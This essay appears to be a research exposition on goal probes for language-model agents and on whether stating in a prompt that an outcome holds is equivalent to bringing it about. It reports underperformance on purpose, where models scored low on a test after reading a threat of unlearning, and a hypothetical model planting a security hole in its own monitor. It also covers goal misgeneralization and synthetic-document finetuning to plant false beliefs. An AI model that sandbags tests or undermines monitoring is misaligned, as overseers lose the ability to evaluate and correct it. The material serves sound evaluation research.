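# Does telling a language model its goal is achieved count as intervening on the world?

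## Telling an agent its goal is achieved, and achieving it

A goal probe is an experiment that changes one thing about an agent's situation to learn which outcomes the agent is acting for. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants, which makes them grow. If the plants were sure to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so growth is her reason for watering them. If she still watered them, she would have some other reason, such as liking the half hour outdoors.

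The test does not rely on Alice's own account of her motives, so it is useful for agents whose accounts nobody can check. Ward and colleagues built a formal definition of intention on it. The story leaves out how Alice learns that the plants will grow. If a gardener secretly installs a sprinkler, Alice keeps watering even though the plants are already safe. She may stop if a neighbour tells her about a sprinkler that does not exist, and then the plants die.

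Telling an agent that a sprinkler is on does not turn it on. Yet in tests of language models, the tester often types a sentence saying that an outcome already holds, instead of bringing it about, and watches whether the model's behaviour changes.

### What reaches a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text in response. In a commercial product, several people write parts of the prompt. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude models should behave, distinguishes operators from users. Operators are the businesses and individuals who build products on the model. They usually write the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user may never see. Users write the messages in the conversation.

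A model on its own can only write, so a developer gives it tools to let it act. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, describes the process. The developer lists the available operations and the form each request must take. The model writes a request in that form, for instance to list the files in a folder. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the output to the conversation as a tool result. The model reads the result and writes either another request, which repeats the cycle, or a final answer, which ends it. An agentic setting is one in which a model acts through tools over several steps and sees the results. From here on, "agent" mostly means a language model in such a setting.

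An agent of this kind can do real things, such as deleting a file or sending an email. But it learns about files only from the text in its prompt and tool results. If neither mentions a file, that file doesn't affect the agent's next step.

Telling an agent that its goal is achieved means stating in the prompt that the outcome holds, whether or not it does. This is a somewhat plausible substitute for achieving the goal, because if the tester created a real file, the agent would only ever see it as a line of text that the tester could have typed. But developers try to make models treat text differently depending on where it comes from. Anthropic wants Claude to treat an operator's messages like those of a fairly trusted manager, and a user's like those of a fairly trusted adult stranger. Tool results are among what Anthropic calls conversational inputs, which Claude should weigh as evidence.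 Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there are clear signs of a fault, but it should treat any instructions in a tool result as information, not as commands it must follow. The same words can therefore carry different weight in a system prompt, a user's message and a file listing. Experiments are needed to find out how far a given model makes these distinctions.

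### What "belief" and "goal" mean here

A goal probe needs both words only in a thin sense, so using them doesn't require settling whether machines have minds. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's approach, in which a system has a belief to the extent that an observer can predict its behaviour by modelling it as an agent with that belief. The philosopher Chalmers uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. This usage doesn't imply that a model is conscious.

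Researchers can test whether the word "belief" is useful, even in the thin sense. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases. They did this for three tasks: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or a bet that depended on the same unknown fact. They used the answers to some of the questions to infer a single number for each case, the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the answers they had held back.

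For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-back answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. So for a strong model, "it believes the patient is probably ill" is a useful summary of what it will do across many differently worded requests. But the models were answering questions about yes-or-no facts, so the result does not establish how an agent halfway through a task will respond to a claim someone has typed into its prompt.

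*AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a similar definition for "goal" from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who says that an agent desires an outcome if it is inclined to do the things that would probably produce that outcome if its beliefs were true. The condition about beliefs is important. For example, a traveller who wants to catch the nine o'clock train but believes it leaves at half past nine may arrive too late, and an observer who knew only the real timetable might conclude that she did not much care about catching it. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets an observer guess the third. They point out that an observer usually has a fair idea of an animal's desires, since feeding and fleeing explain so much of what animals do. With language models, both the desires and the beliefs are in doubt, and many combinations of the two may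 fit the same actions.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that such measures show only how well a formal model fits the system. This objection doesn't rule out using a goal probe if its users claim to learn only whether "it is acting for this outcome" predicts the agent's behaviour better than rival descriptions do.

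*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple comparison of this kind. GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI, had to find its way across a small maze, one square at a time, using a text map. In one version, a locked door blocked the route, and the agent had to fetch a key first. It picked up the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Most of the key-fetching, then, was for getting through the door. It is harder to explain why the agent still sometimes fetched the key when it had no use. Of the moves that strayed from the best route, 75 per cent went towards the useless key, which Arghal and colleagues treat as a distraction.

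The agent in that maze could see the whole map at every step, so when the researchers changed the maze, they also changed the agent's information. An agent on a real computer sees only what it requests, so its environment can change without its information changing, and vice versa.

### A backup in a folder

Suppose a company asks an agent to make sure that a folder called "backups" contains a backup of its orders database. Any copy from which the company could restore the database will do, anywhere in the folder. The agent can list folders, read files and run commands. At the start, the folder contains some old subfolders but no usable copy. The agent lists the folder, looks in the newest subfolder and finds nothing it can use. It then exports the database, checks the new file and reports that the job is done.

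That is good behaviour, but it doesn't show what the agent was acting for. Its goal may have been for a backup to exist, or it may have been something that normally accompanies a backup, such as having run the export command or having a tidy report to show a reviewer. To investigate, a tester can adapt the method from Alice's garden by making the backup certain and seeing whether the agent still produces one.

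The tester can add a sentence to the prompt stating that a valid backup is already in the folder, without changing the folder. Or the tester can make an environment intervention, which means changing the world or sandbox in which the agent works so that the outcome is real there. (A sandbox is a sealed-off computer on which an agent can do no outside damage.) Here that means putting a valid backup in the folder, and the tester has to decide where. The agent will come across a backup in the newest subfolder, but not one in a subfolder from years ago that it never opened in any earlier run.

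The table shows what to expect from an agent whose goal really is for a backup to exist, and that can recognise one.

| Condition | Valid backup in the folder? | What the agent has to go on | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No | File listings that show no backup | Makes a backup |
| Told | No | A sentence in the prompt, and the same listings if it looks | Stops if it takes the sentence as true; otherwise looks, finds nothing and makes a backup |
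| Visible backup | Yes | The file itself | Checks the file and stops |
| Hidden backup | Yes | The same listings as with no change | Makes a second backup |

The goal is the same in every row, but the behaviour differs. With the hidden backup, the company has what it asked for before the agent takes its first step. The agent still works as if the folder had no backup in it, because every piece of text it receives before the export is the same as it would be without one. A tester who concluded that the agent was never trying to get a backup, because it carried on when one was guaranteed, would be making the same mistake as the observer with the railway timetable.

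In the reverse case, the tester tells the agent that there is a backup when there isn't one. The agent may well stop, because it acts on what it takes to be true, and the tester has tried to change that directly. Any change aimed at what a model takes to be true is a belief intervention, and telling is the easiest kind. This could look like the better way to test goals, because if behaviour depends on belief anyway, the tester could change the belief and leave the folder alone.

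The tester controls what the agent is told but has no direct control over what it believes. An agent that cares a great deal about the backup has good reason to check for itself, since the company could lose its data if the tester is wrong. It checks, finds no backup and makes one. Mechanical scoring would fail this careful agent because it kept working after the tester said the outcome was assured. An agent that acts only to satisfy the person who reads its report may stop at once, because it takes the tester's sentence as a hint that nobody wants any more work done. The same scoring would wrongly identify this agent as the one that cares about backups.

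The visible backup avoids that mix-up, because an agent that checks finds that the outcome holds. The tester still has to make sure that the agent looked at the file and judged it good. An agent that mistook the file for last month's copy and replaced it would again seem not to care about the outcome.

### Why testers want to know

The people who test models before and after release worry less about a spare copy of a database than about goals such as avoiding shutdown or getting round human oversight. A record of good behaviour is weak evidence that a model lacks those goals. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with goals its developers never intended could still behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, whenever that served those goals. Testers therefore have to find out which goals the good behaviour serves.

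The same problem arises when a model behaves badly. Gerson and Aditya, who studied this in MATS, an AI safety research training programme, imagine a developer who catches a model putting a security hole into the code that monitors it. If the model misunderstood its instructions, the developer should fix the instructions. If it was trying to escape monitoring, the problem is far more serious, and the developer may underreact while the motive is unclear.

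Gerson and Aditya's own experiments show how easily a tester can pick the wrong motive. They gave DeepSeek R1 an arithmetic test that it could have answered almost perfectly. A file on the machine warned that a model scoring above 50 per cent would not be deployed and would undergo "unlearning". R1 scored at or below the threshold in about 60 per cent of runs, which looks like self-preservation. But its written reasoning showed that it had often concluded that its testers wanted a low score. When Gerson and Aditya rewrote the material to make the testers' wishes clearer, the rate fell to 6.5 per cent with one version and 4.2 per cent with another. For OpenAI's o3, it fell from 31.6 per cent to zero.

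Gerson and Aditya conclude that the low scores came entirely from confusion about what the user wanted. Confusion was probably the main cause, but it is hard to change only one thing when editing the text a model reads, and their edits also made the threat less prominent. One version labelled the passage as something for developers that models should ignore, and the other moved it into a log of past changes. Some of the drop could have come from the threat being less prominent.

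They also report that good test environments take a lot of time and effort to build. Typing a sentence takes seconds, so if telling an agent its goal is achieved worked as well as achieving it, testers could run thousands of goal probes with the effort it takes to build a few sandboxes. If it works only sometimes, testers need to know when, because otherwise they may pass a model with an unwanted goal or suspect a harmless one. Does a tester who tells an agent that an outcome holds, and sees whether it stops or carries on, learn the same thing about its goals as one who makes the outcome hold?

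## The causal definition of intention and its first test on a language model

Ward and colleagues turn the story of Alice and her plants into a test by first restating it as a rule about choices. An agent took an action in order to cause an outcome if some other action would have suited it just as well, had that other action also been certain to cause the outcome. In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money were coming anyway, Bob would leave the garage standing, so he intended to get the money. He would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew that he would.

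Ward and colleagues' rule counts an outcome as intended if the agent aims at it, but not if the agent merely foresees it. The law sometimes counts foreseen outcomes too. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, discusses a plane owner who plants a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone on board will almost certainly die. A jury in England can convict him of murder, although he had no wish to kill anyone. Under the rule, he did not intend the deaths. So even when a goal probe built on the rule shows that an agent was not aiming at some harm, the agent may still have foreseen it.

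### Writing the rule as an inequality

The formal definition of intention uses a structural causal influence model. This is a causal graph with chance variables, which describe the state of the world, decision variables, which describe what the agent does, and utility variables, which are numbers the agent tries to maximize. Every variable except a decision has a function that computes its value from the variables with arrows pointing into it. An arrow into a decision means that the agent can observe that variable before choosing. Randomness comes from inputs outside the graph, and a "setting" assigns a value to each of these inputs. A policy is a rule that takes what the agent observes and returns a decision.

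The agent that has to make sure a backup of the orders database exists must decide whether to export the database. Exporting produces a valid backup and uses up disk space. With made-up numbers, the agent's utility is 10 if there is a valid backup, minus 1 if it exports, and disk space doesn't affect it. On half of all nights, a scheduled job writes a valid backup by itself, and the agent can't tell in advance which nights.

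An intervention on a variable replaces its function with another. To guarantee the backup, the modeller replaces the function for "valid backup" with one that always returns "yes".

| Policy | Expected utility as things stand | Expected utility with the backup guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Export the database | 9 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 5 | 10 |

As things stand, the agent does better by exporting. With the backup guaranteed, it does better by doing nothing. Ward and colleagues' definition of subjective intention, their Definition 6, compares the 9 at the top left with the 10 at the bottom right. Write π for the policy the agent follows, π′ for an alternative, U for utility and Y for the set of variables that the modeller fixes. The central condition is:

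E(U under π) ≤ E(U under π′, with Y fixed as π would have left it)

E is the expected value, the average over settings. For the backup, the condition is 9 ≤ 10, which is true, so the backup was a reason for exporting. If the modeller fixes the disk space instead, doing nothing still yields 5. The condition becomes 9 ≤ 5, which is false, so using up the disk was not a reason for exporting.

The condition also holds if the modeller fixes the backup and the disk space together, so Definition 6 requires Y to be minimal, meaning that no variable can be removed from Y without breaking the inequality. Disk space can be removed, so it doesn't count.

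A minimal set can still have several members. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes a man who bombs a lunch table because he wants both people sitting there dead. If either were sure to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other. A test that fixed one death at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither. He would give up the plan only if both deaths were certain anyway, so the minimal set contains both, and he intended each of them.

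The settings must also be minimal. On nights when the scheduled job runs, the backup will exist whatever the agent does, so the modeller needs to fix the backup only on the other nights to bring the value of doing nothing up to 10. The agent therefore intentionally causes the backup only on those other nights. Ward and colleagues call a fix that applies only in some settings a contextual intervention. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then its decision was an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model, and the graph must contain a path from the decision through the outcome to the agent's utility. In the example, no arrow leads from disk space to utility, so the path condition rules out disk space as an intended outcome without any arithmetic.

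Much of this definition comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, including the inequality, the minimal set and the comparison of a policy with a chosen set of alternatives. Ward and colleagues mainly change the condition for bringing about a particular outcome intentionally. The older definition required the agent to regard that outcome as the best one possible. Ward and colleagues object to this using the example of a video recommender that scores highest when a viewer happens to fall asleep with the app running. The recommender can't make anyone fall asleep, yet under the older definition that is the only case in which it intends the viewer to watch.

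They also checked their definition against seven requirements from Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021). Three of these are that intending an end means intending the necessary steps towards it, that intent doesn't depend on success, and that the effects that matter are the ones the agent itself foresees.

The foresight requirement makes Definition 6 subjective. The graph in the inequality represents the world as the agent believes it to be, even if the agent is wrong. Ward and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy, in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not run the man over in order to kill his uncle, because he believed the pedestrian was someone else. The account of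 commitment in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, similarly depends on what the agent believes. Under this account, an agent's pursuit of a goal should fall off sharply only when the agent believes that it has achieved the goal or can no longer do so.

On this definition, the hidden backup does not test subjective intention, because the guarantee has to hold in the agent's own model. Intervening on the agent's belief is the right way to test it, if the intervention succeeds in changing the belief.

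### Reading intention off behaviour

Nobody can look up the causal graph that a language model uses, or be sure that it uses one. Ward and colleagues therefore want a definition that an observer can apply from outside, and they build it on an idea from Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022). *Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Suppose a mouse is in the middle of a row of three squares, with cheese on the right nine times out of ten. If somebody reverses the odds and the mouse becomes aware of it, the mouse starts going left. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it does nothing different when somebody widens the pipe.

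Ward and colleagues represent such a system as a policy oracle, a function that takes an intervention and returns the policy the system adopts under it. Behavioural intention, their Definition 13, keeps the minimal sets and settings of Definition 6 but replaces the utility inequality with an observation, so the tester doesn't need to know what the agent wants. The tester fixes some outcomes at the values that the agent's policy produces. If the oracle then returns a different policy, the agent intended those outcomes. The graph now represents the environment as it actually is, and Ward and colleagues call it the objective model.

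They then prove, in Theorem 14, that the two definitions agree under two assumptions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning it adopts a policy with the highest expected utility under every intervention. It must also follow its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative, so it takes the alternative in a tie.

Both halves of the proof use the fact that fixing outcomes at the values π would have given them makes no difference to an agent that keeps following π. In the top row of the table, this agent gets 9 either way.

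Suppose the agent switches from π to π′ when the tester fixes Y, but had no subjective intention to cause those outcomes. Then the inequality fails, so π was worth more before the fix than π′ is worth after it. The fix doesn't change the value of π, so π is still worth more than π′ afterwards, and an optimal agent would not have switched. This contradiction shows that behavioural intention implies subjective intention.

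For the other direction, suppose the inequality holds, so that π′ after the fix is worth at least as much as π. If π′ is worth more, π is no longer optimal and the agent drops it. If the two are worth the same, the agent can follow either and still be optimal, and only the assumption about ties makes it switch.

Ties could easily come up in practice. If exporting carried no penalty for the agent, both policies would be worth 10 once the backup was certain, and an agent that cared only about backups would lose nothing by making another. Kenton and colleagues also need a rule for ties, so they have the agent rank its policies in a fixed order and pick the first of the best ones. An agent that ranked exporting first would follow that rule and keep exporting. So carrying on after a supposed goal is assured counts as evidence against that goal only if carrying on has a penalty for the agent.

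Robust optimality is a much stronger assumption, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far it holds for language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how fully models of the time used their abilities to pursue a given goal, in tasks such as measuring blocks and building towers from them. Most fell short, although the two best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came so close to full use that the shortfall might have been noise. Those models are long out of date, but the finding illustrates how the theorem can fail to apply. An agent may want an outcome and still adapt badly when it is fixed, for instance because the agent didn't check whether it had been.

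Definition 13 also accepts any difference in policy, whatever produced it, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it could ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems. Definitions 6 and 13 are easy to conflate. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' account and describes it as behavioural rather than mentalistic. That description fits Definition 13 but not Definition 6, which depends throughout on what the agent believes.

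### How the agent finds out

A policy oracle receives the intervention as its input. If the intervention adds a hidden backup, the oracle for a backup-seeking agent returns "do nothing", because that is the best policy in the changed environment. A real agent that exports the database anyway isn't robustly optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The mathematics doesn't specify how the agent learns of the change, and the difference between telling the agent about a change and making the change matters at that step.

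Kenton and colleagues say explicitly that the agent has to know about the intervention. They distinguish interventions made before the agent selects its policy, which it knows about and can adapt to, from interventions made afterwards without its knowledge. Only the first kind reveals the agent's goals. In their examples, the mouse can learn about a change from repeated trials, and a person can be told in ordinary language. A game-playing program that has finished training will generally pursue a different policy only if somebody retrains it in the new environment, so they count the program together with its training process as an agent, but usually not the finished program alone.

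A language model can adapt in any of these ways. It can observe the change, for example by listing a folder and finding a backup there. Somebody can tell it about the change. A developer can also retrain it, either in an environment where the outcome always holds or on text that describes it as holding. When an agent observes the change, its action can change without its policy changing. For example, an agent that always looks first, and exports only if it finds no backup, follows the same policy whether or not there is a backup. In their experiments, Ward and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a model has adapted its policy whenever the meaning of its output changes.

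They cite a theorem from Richens and Everitt (2024), *Robust agents learn causal world models*, for support. If an agent makes near-optimal decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximately correct causal model of that environment, and an observer can in principle recover the model from the agent's policies. This would make the agent's model of the world much closer to the tester's. But the theorem is about agents that receive a description of each change. Richens and Everitt compare them to a doctor who moves to a new ward, knows what treatment the patients there have had, and must make the right decisions without trial and error. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as labeling a picture, while a goal probe is about outcomes that the agent's decision does affect. Richens and Everitt expect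 the result to extend to such cases, but they haven't proved it.

Arghal and colleagues point to a proof that differences between an agent's model and the real environment strictly limit what anyone can infer about the agent's goals from its behaviour. They therefore judged their maze-running agent against its own beliefs about the maze as well as against the actual maze.

### CoinRun

Ward and colleagues first apply Definition 13 to a case in which researchers did change the environment. That environment was CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced to test how well programs perform on levels they weren't trained on. The character starts at the far left and a coin lies at the far right, with obstacles and enemies in between. The only reward is for getting the coin, which also ends the level.

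Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels with the coin in its usual place, then moved the coin to random spots that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained with the coin placed randomly in just 2 per cent of levels were much more likely to go for it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, got a similar result by training an agent with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level. That agent then collected coins anywhere in the level.

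Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent with the standard training did not intend to get the coin, since it kept to its course when the coin was within easy reach. The agent with the more varied training changed course, so it did intend to get the coin. Nobody had to tell either agent that the coin had moved, because each chose its moves from the screen image, which showed the coin's new position. As with a backup in plain view, moving the coin both changed the world and informed the agent.

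However, Ward and colleagues describe the coin as placed directly in front of the agent, whereas Langosco and colleagues put it at random reachable spots. Putting the coin within reach doesn't guarantee that the agent gets it. If a tester guaranteed the coin by handing it over at the start, the level would end, leaving no further behaviour to observe.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often get it, because the coin is often in the way, so testing for indifference also requires a comparison with an agent that cannot be pursuing the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, found that an agent with the standard training got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by working out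 how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their standard agent missed the coin slightly less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so it may not have been wholly indifferent.

### The GPT-4 demonstrations

Ward and colleagues then tried the same definition on GPT-4, released in 2023. They wrote a prompt, recorded the reply, edited the prompt to hold some outcome fixed, and checked whether the meaning of the reply changed. They published one transcript per condition and did not report how often each result occurred, although a model's reply to the same prompt can vary between runs. GPT-4 is also many generations behind the models of late 2026. The demonstrations are interesting now mainly because they established the method.

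In one example, a user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 advised him to call the emergency services at once and not to treat himself. When Ward and colleagues added a sentence to the user's message saying that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4's answer changed to yes, provided he wasn't allergic. They take this change, once help was assured, as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

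If the ambulance was the reason for the first reply, that was presumably because of what an ambulance leads to. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024), which develops a version of the same test, treats this as a general difficulty. Compagno imagines researchers who want to know why people practise sport. They can test whether athletes train for medals by barring them from competitions and seeing whether they still train. But exercise leads to weight loss, weight loss to fitness and fitness to a longer life, and finding out which of these an athlete is after takes separate experiments. Ward and colleagues' definition counts the steps on the way to a goal as intended along with the goal, so the ambulance result can be correct without settling whether GPT-4 was acting for the patient's survival, for his being in someone else's care, or for having given the standard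 advice.

In another set of demonstrations, a system prompt gave GPT-4 the explicit goal of making the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 replied with a riddle about a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already suggested a banana, GPT-4 agreed that it was a great choice and gave no riddle. When the user suggested an apple instead, GPT-4 approved of the apple but still hinted at a yellow fruit that monkeys love.

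The apple is the best feature of the series. It shows that GPT-4 didn't abandon its efforts just because the user had named a fruit, just as the invisible coin shows how often an agent picks up coins by accident. The ambulance demonstration has no comparable check. One could add a different reassuring sentence, for example that the user's sister was on her way over, and see whether GPT-4 still insisted on the emergency call.

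A further version added an intermediate step. The system prompt said that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and it asked GPT-4 to write out its reasoning along with each message. GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, and it hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. Once the user had said "monkey", it turned to "banana". Ward and colleagues present this as an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues as a means to something else and drops once it is achieved. This is weaker evidence than the banana and apple example. The prompt had laid out the plan, and nobody guaranteed that the user would say "monkey", since the user said it in response to GPT-4's hints. Definition 13 requires comparing two versions of the same situation, and the transcript shows only an agent moving on after a success.

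The last demonstration went wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate into English a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, and GPT-4 did. When Ward and colleagues added a sentence in which the user said he already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, Definition 13 implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make the explosive, since it stopped once he supposedly had that knowledge.

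Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was until the added sentence named the explosive. In that case it was in the same position as Louis, who didn't know that the pedestrian was his uncle, and it did not intend to teach anyone anything. Or GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, and naming the explosive may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, both of which its training had encouraged. In that case the added sentence changed GPT-4's goals, and the original translation may have been intentional.

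On either explanation, the refusal has nothing to do with the user's already having the knowledge. The sentence was supposed to fix one outcome, but it also changed either what GPT-4 took the text to be or how it weighed its aims. Added sentences can easily have such side effects. This one was easy to notice because the conclusion was absurd, but the conclusion in the ambulance demonstration was plausible, so a similar side effect could have gone unnoticed there.

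Later work has used the test more than it has checked it. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) used Ward and colleagues' definition to build sets of test cases to find out whether language models consistently intend outcomes that are helpful, harmless or useful as a means to other things, and concluded that they can. Using sets of cases improves on single transcripts, but the paper explains the method by retelling the ambulance story, in which the outcome counts as fixed once the user says that an ambulance is coming.

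### The prompt as the model's environment

Ward and colleagues treat an edited prompt as an intervention because they regard the prompt as the model's environment. When they argue that GPT-4 is roughly a policy oracle, they say it adapts to changes in its environment and put the word "prompt" in brackets after "environment". They draw a chat as a causal graph in which the prompt is a chance variable with an arrow to the model's message, so changing the prompt is an intervention in the ordinary sense.

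They could have defended this further. The heart attack and the ambulance were both sentences typed by a researcher. When a situation is made up in words, editing the words is the only way to change it. It would be odd to accept that the first sentence gives someone in the scenario a heart attack but deny that the second sends an ambulance there.

The theory also seems to require that the agent be told about the intervention. Kenton and colleagues say the agent must be aware of it, and they mention ordinary language as an easy way to inform a human. Richens and Everitt's theorem is about agents that receive a description of what has changed. A sentence in the prompt looks like such a description, while a hidden backup comes without one.

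Finally, the modeller chooses the variables. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility can depend on which other variables the graph includes. Their main practical advice is that it should be clear how to measure and set each variable. "What the prompt says about an ambulance" meets this standard well, because anyone can read the prompt and change it in seconds. An ambulance's actual location is harder to measure and set.

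These arguments justify the method for one purpose, which is finding out how a model will respond to a described situation when it gives a single reply and cannot look anything up. The description is then the only thing an experimenter can vary, and the model will not later encounter anything that contradicts it.

However, they don't support a conclusion about ambulances without a further assumption. If the variable is the prompt's text, then fixing it shows how GPT-4 responds to that text. To conclude that GPT-4 wanted the user to have an ambulance, a tester also has to assume that GPT-4 took the sentence as establishing that help was coming. Readers of a short story do take the narrator's sentences as establishing facts, but in the demonstration the sentence comes from a frightened user, and real users can be wrong about whether help is coming. The tester has guaranteed help only if GPT-4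 took the sentence as a fact about the scenario, rather than as a remark by someone in it.

The appeal to Kenton and colleagues and to Richens and Everitt has a similar gap. In their work, the agent learns of a change that has really taken place, so a policy that suits the description also suits the environment. When a tester only tells a model that its goal is achieved, the reported change has not happened. This may do no harm in a one-reply chat, but in an agentic setting the model can check the environment and find that the report is false.

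### Text that is the outcome and text that reports it

In both the "banana" and ambulance demonstrations, the researchers added a few words to the user's message and GPT-4 stopped pressing its point. But in the "banana" demonstration, GPT-4's task was to make the user say a word, and a user whose message contains the word has said it. Nothing else has to be true, and GPT-4 doesn't need to trust anyone. The edit to the prompt was an environment intervention in the full sense because the outcome was itself text in the conversation. The same holds for "monkey".

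The added sentence only reports that an ambulance is coming, and the same sentence could appear if the report were mistaken or invented. The user who says he already knows how to make an explosive is also reporting something about his own mind, and GPT-4 had no means of checking it.

Whether a text is an outcome or only a report of one depends on the goal, not the wording. Suppose an agent's task is to make sure a log file contains the line "backup complete". A tester who writes that line into the log has achieved the goal, and the agent can stop. If the task is instead to make sure the company has a usable backup, the same line is only a report, which the agent has reason to check.

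Ward and colleagues thus made their cleanest interventions on goals they already knew about. The system prompt had told GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana", and the test confirmed that this was its goal. The ambulance case was more useful because nobody had instructed GPT-4 to send the user for help, and the researchers were trying to find out whether that was its goal. But in that case they had only a report to work with. If GPT-4 accepted the report, its change of advice is some evidence that its goal had been to get the user help. A model with the same goal that did not accept the report would have repeated its advice to call, and it would have failed the test just as the careful agent with the backup does.

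## Whether a model believes what the prompt tells it

When a tester tells an agent that a backup exists, the agent may believe the claim, disregard it, or go along with it as fiction. Acceptance means that a model acts on a stated claim as true, not merely as something the prompt says.

Accepting a claim and going along with it can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the agent reads that the folder already contains a valid backup, and stops. To find out whether it accepted the claim, the tester has to check how it handles other questions that depend on the backup. If somebody asks how much disk space the folder takes up, an agent that accepts the claim should include the backup's size. If it then lists the folder and finds no backup, it should suspect that someone has deleted the file, while an agent that was only going along has no reason to suspect this.

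### Belief depth

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) built a set of tests on this idea in *Believe It or Not*. They planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B. They then measured what they call belief depth, or how closely a planted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They sorted the facts into four classes, expecting a claim to be harder to plant the more it contradicts what the model already knows.

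| Class | Example | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the training cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some news coverage |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
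| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science |

They compared three ways of planting a fact. For prompting, they had another model write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. For model editing, they used a technique that finds where the model stores an association, such as the one between cakes and an oven temperature of 350°F, and overwrites it.

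The third method was synthetic document finetuning (SDF), training a model on generated documents written as if a chosen claim were true, so that it comes to believe the claim. First, a description several paragraphs long sets out a world in which the claim holds. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, generates ideas for each kind, then writes and revises the documents. The model under study trains on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a special label on each document, it tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim. The variety of the documents mattered, because a model trained only on paraphrases of the original description answered direct questions just as well but used the claim much less elsewhere.

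Slocum and colleagues tested generality by checking whether the model used a planted claim when the question didn't mention it. For example, after planting the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, they asked for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out.

To test robustness, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a passage that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

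To test how the model represents the planted claims internally, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using the numbers inside the model as it processes each statement. They trained an ordinary probe on general knowledge, then applied it to the planted claims. They also trained a stricter probe on examples that included other planted claims, so that it could pick up any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and real knowledge.

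Model editing did badly throughout. SDF did well on all three tests unless the claim was egregious, in which case the results could be mixed. For example, the model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as the error when asked to criticise a text.

The prompted model consistently used the claim in practical tasks, unless the claim was egregious. It also carried the claim into estimates several steps removed from it. The ordinary probe classified the claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. But the model often abandoned the claim when challenged, and the stricter probe could distinguish it from real knowledge. The only claims that probe could not distinguish were plausible ones planted by SDF, namely all of those dated after the training cutoff and three of the five recent events from before it.

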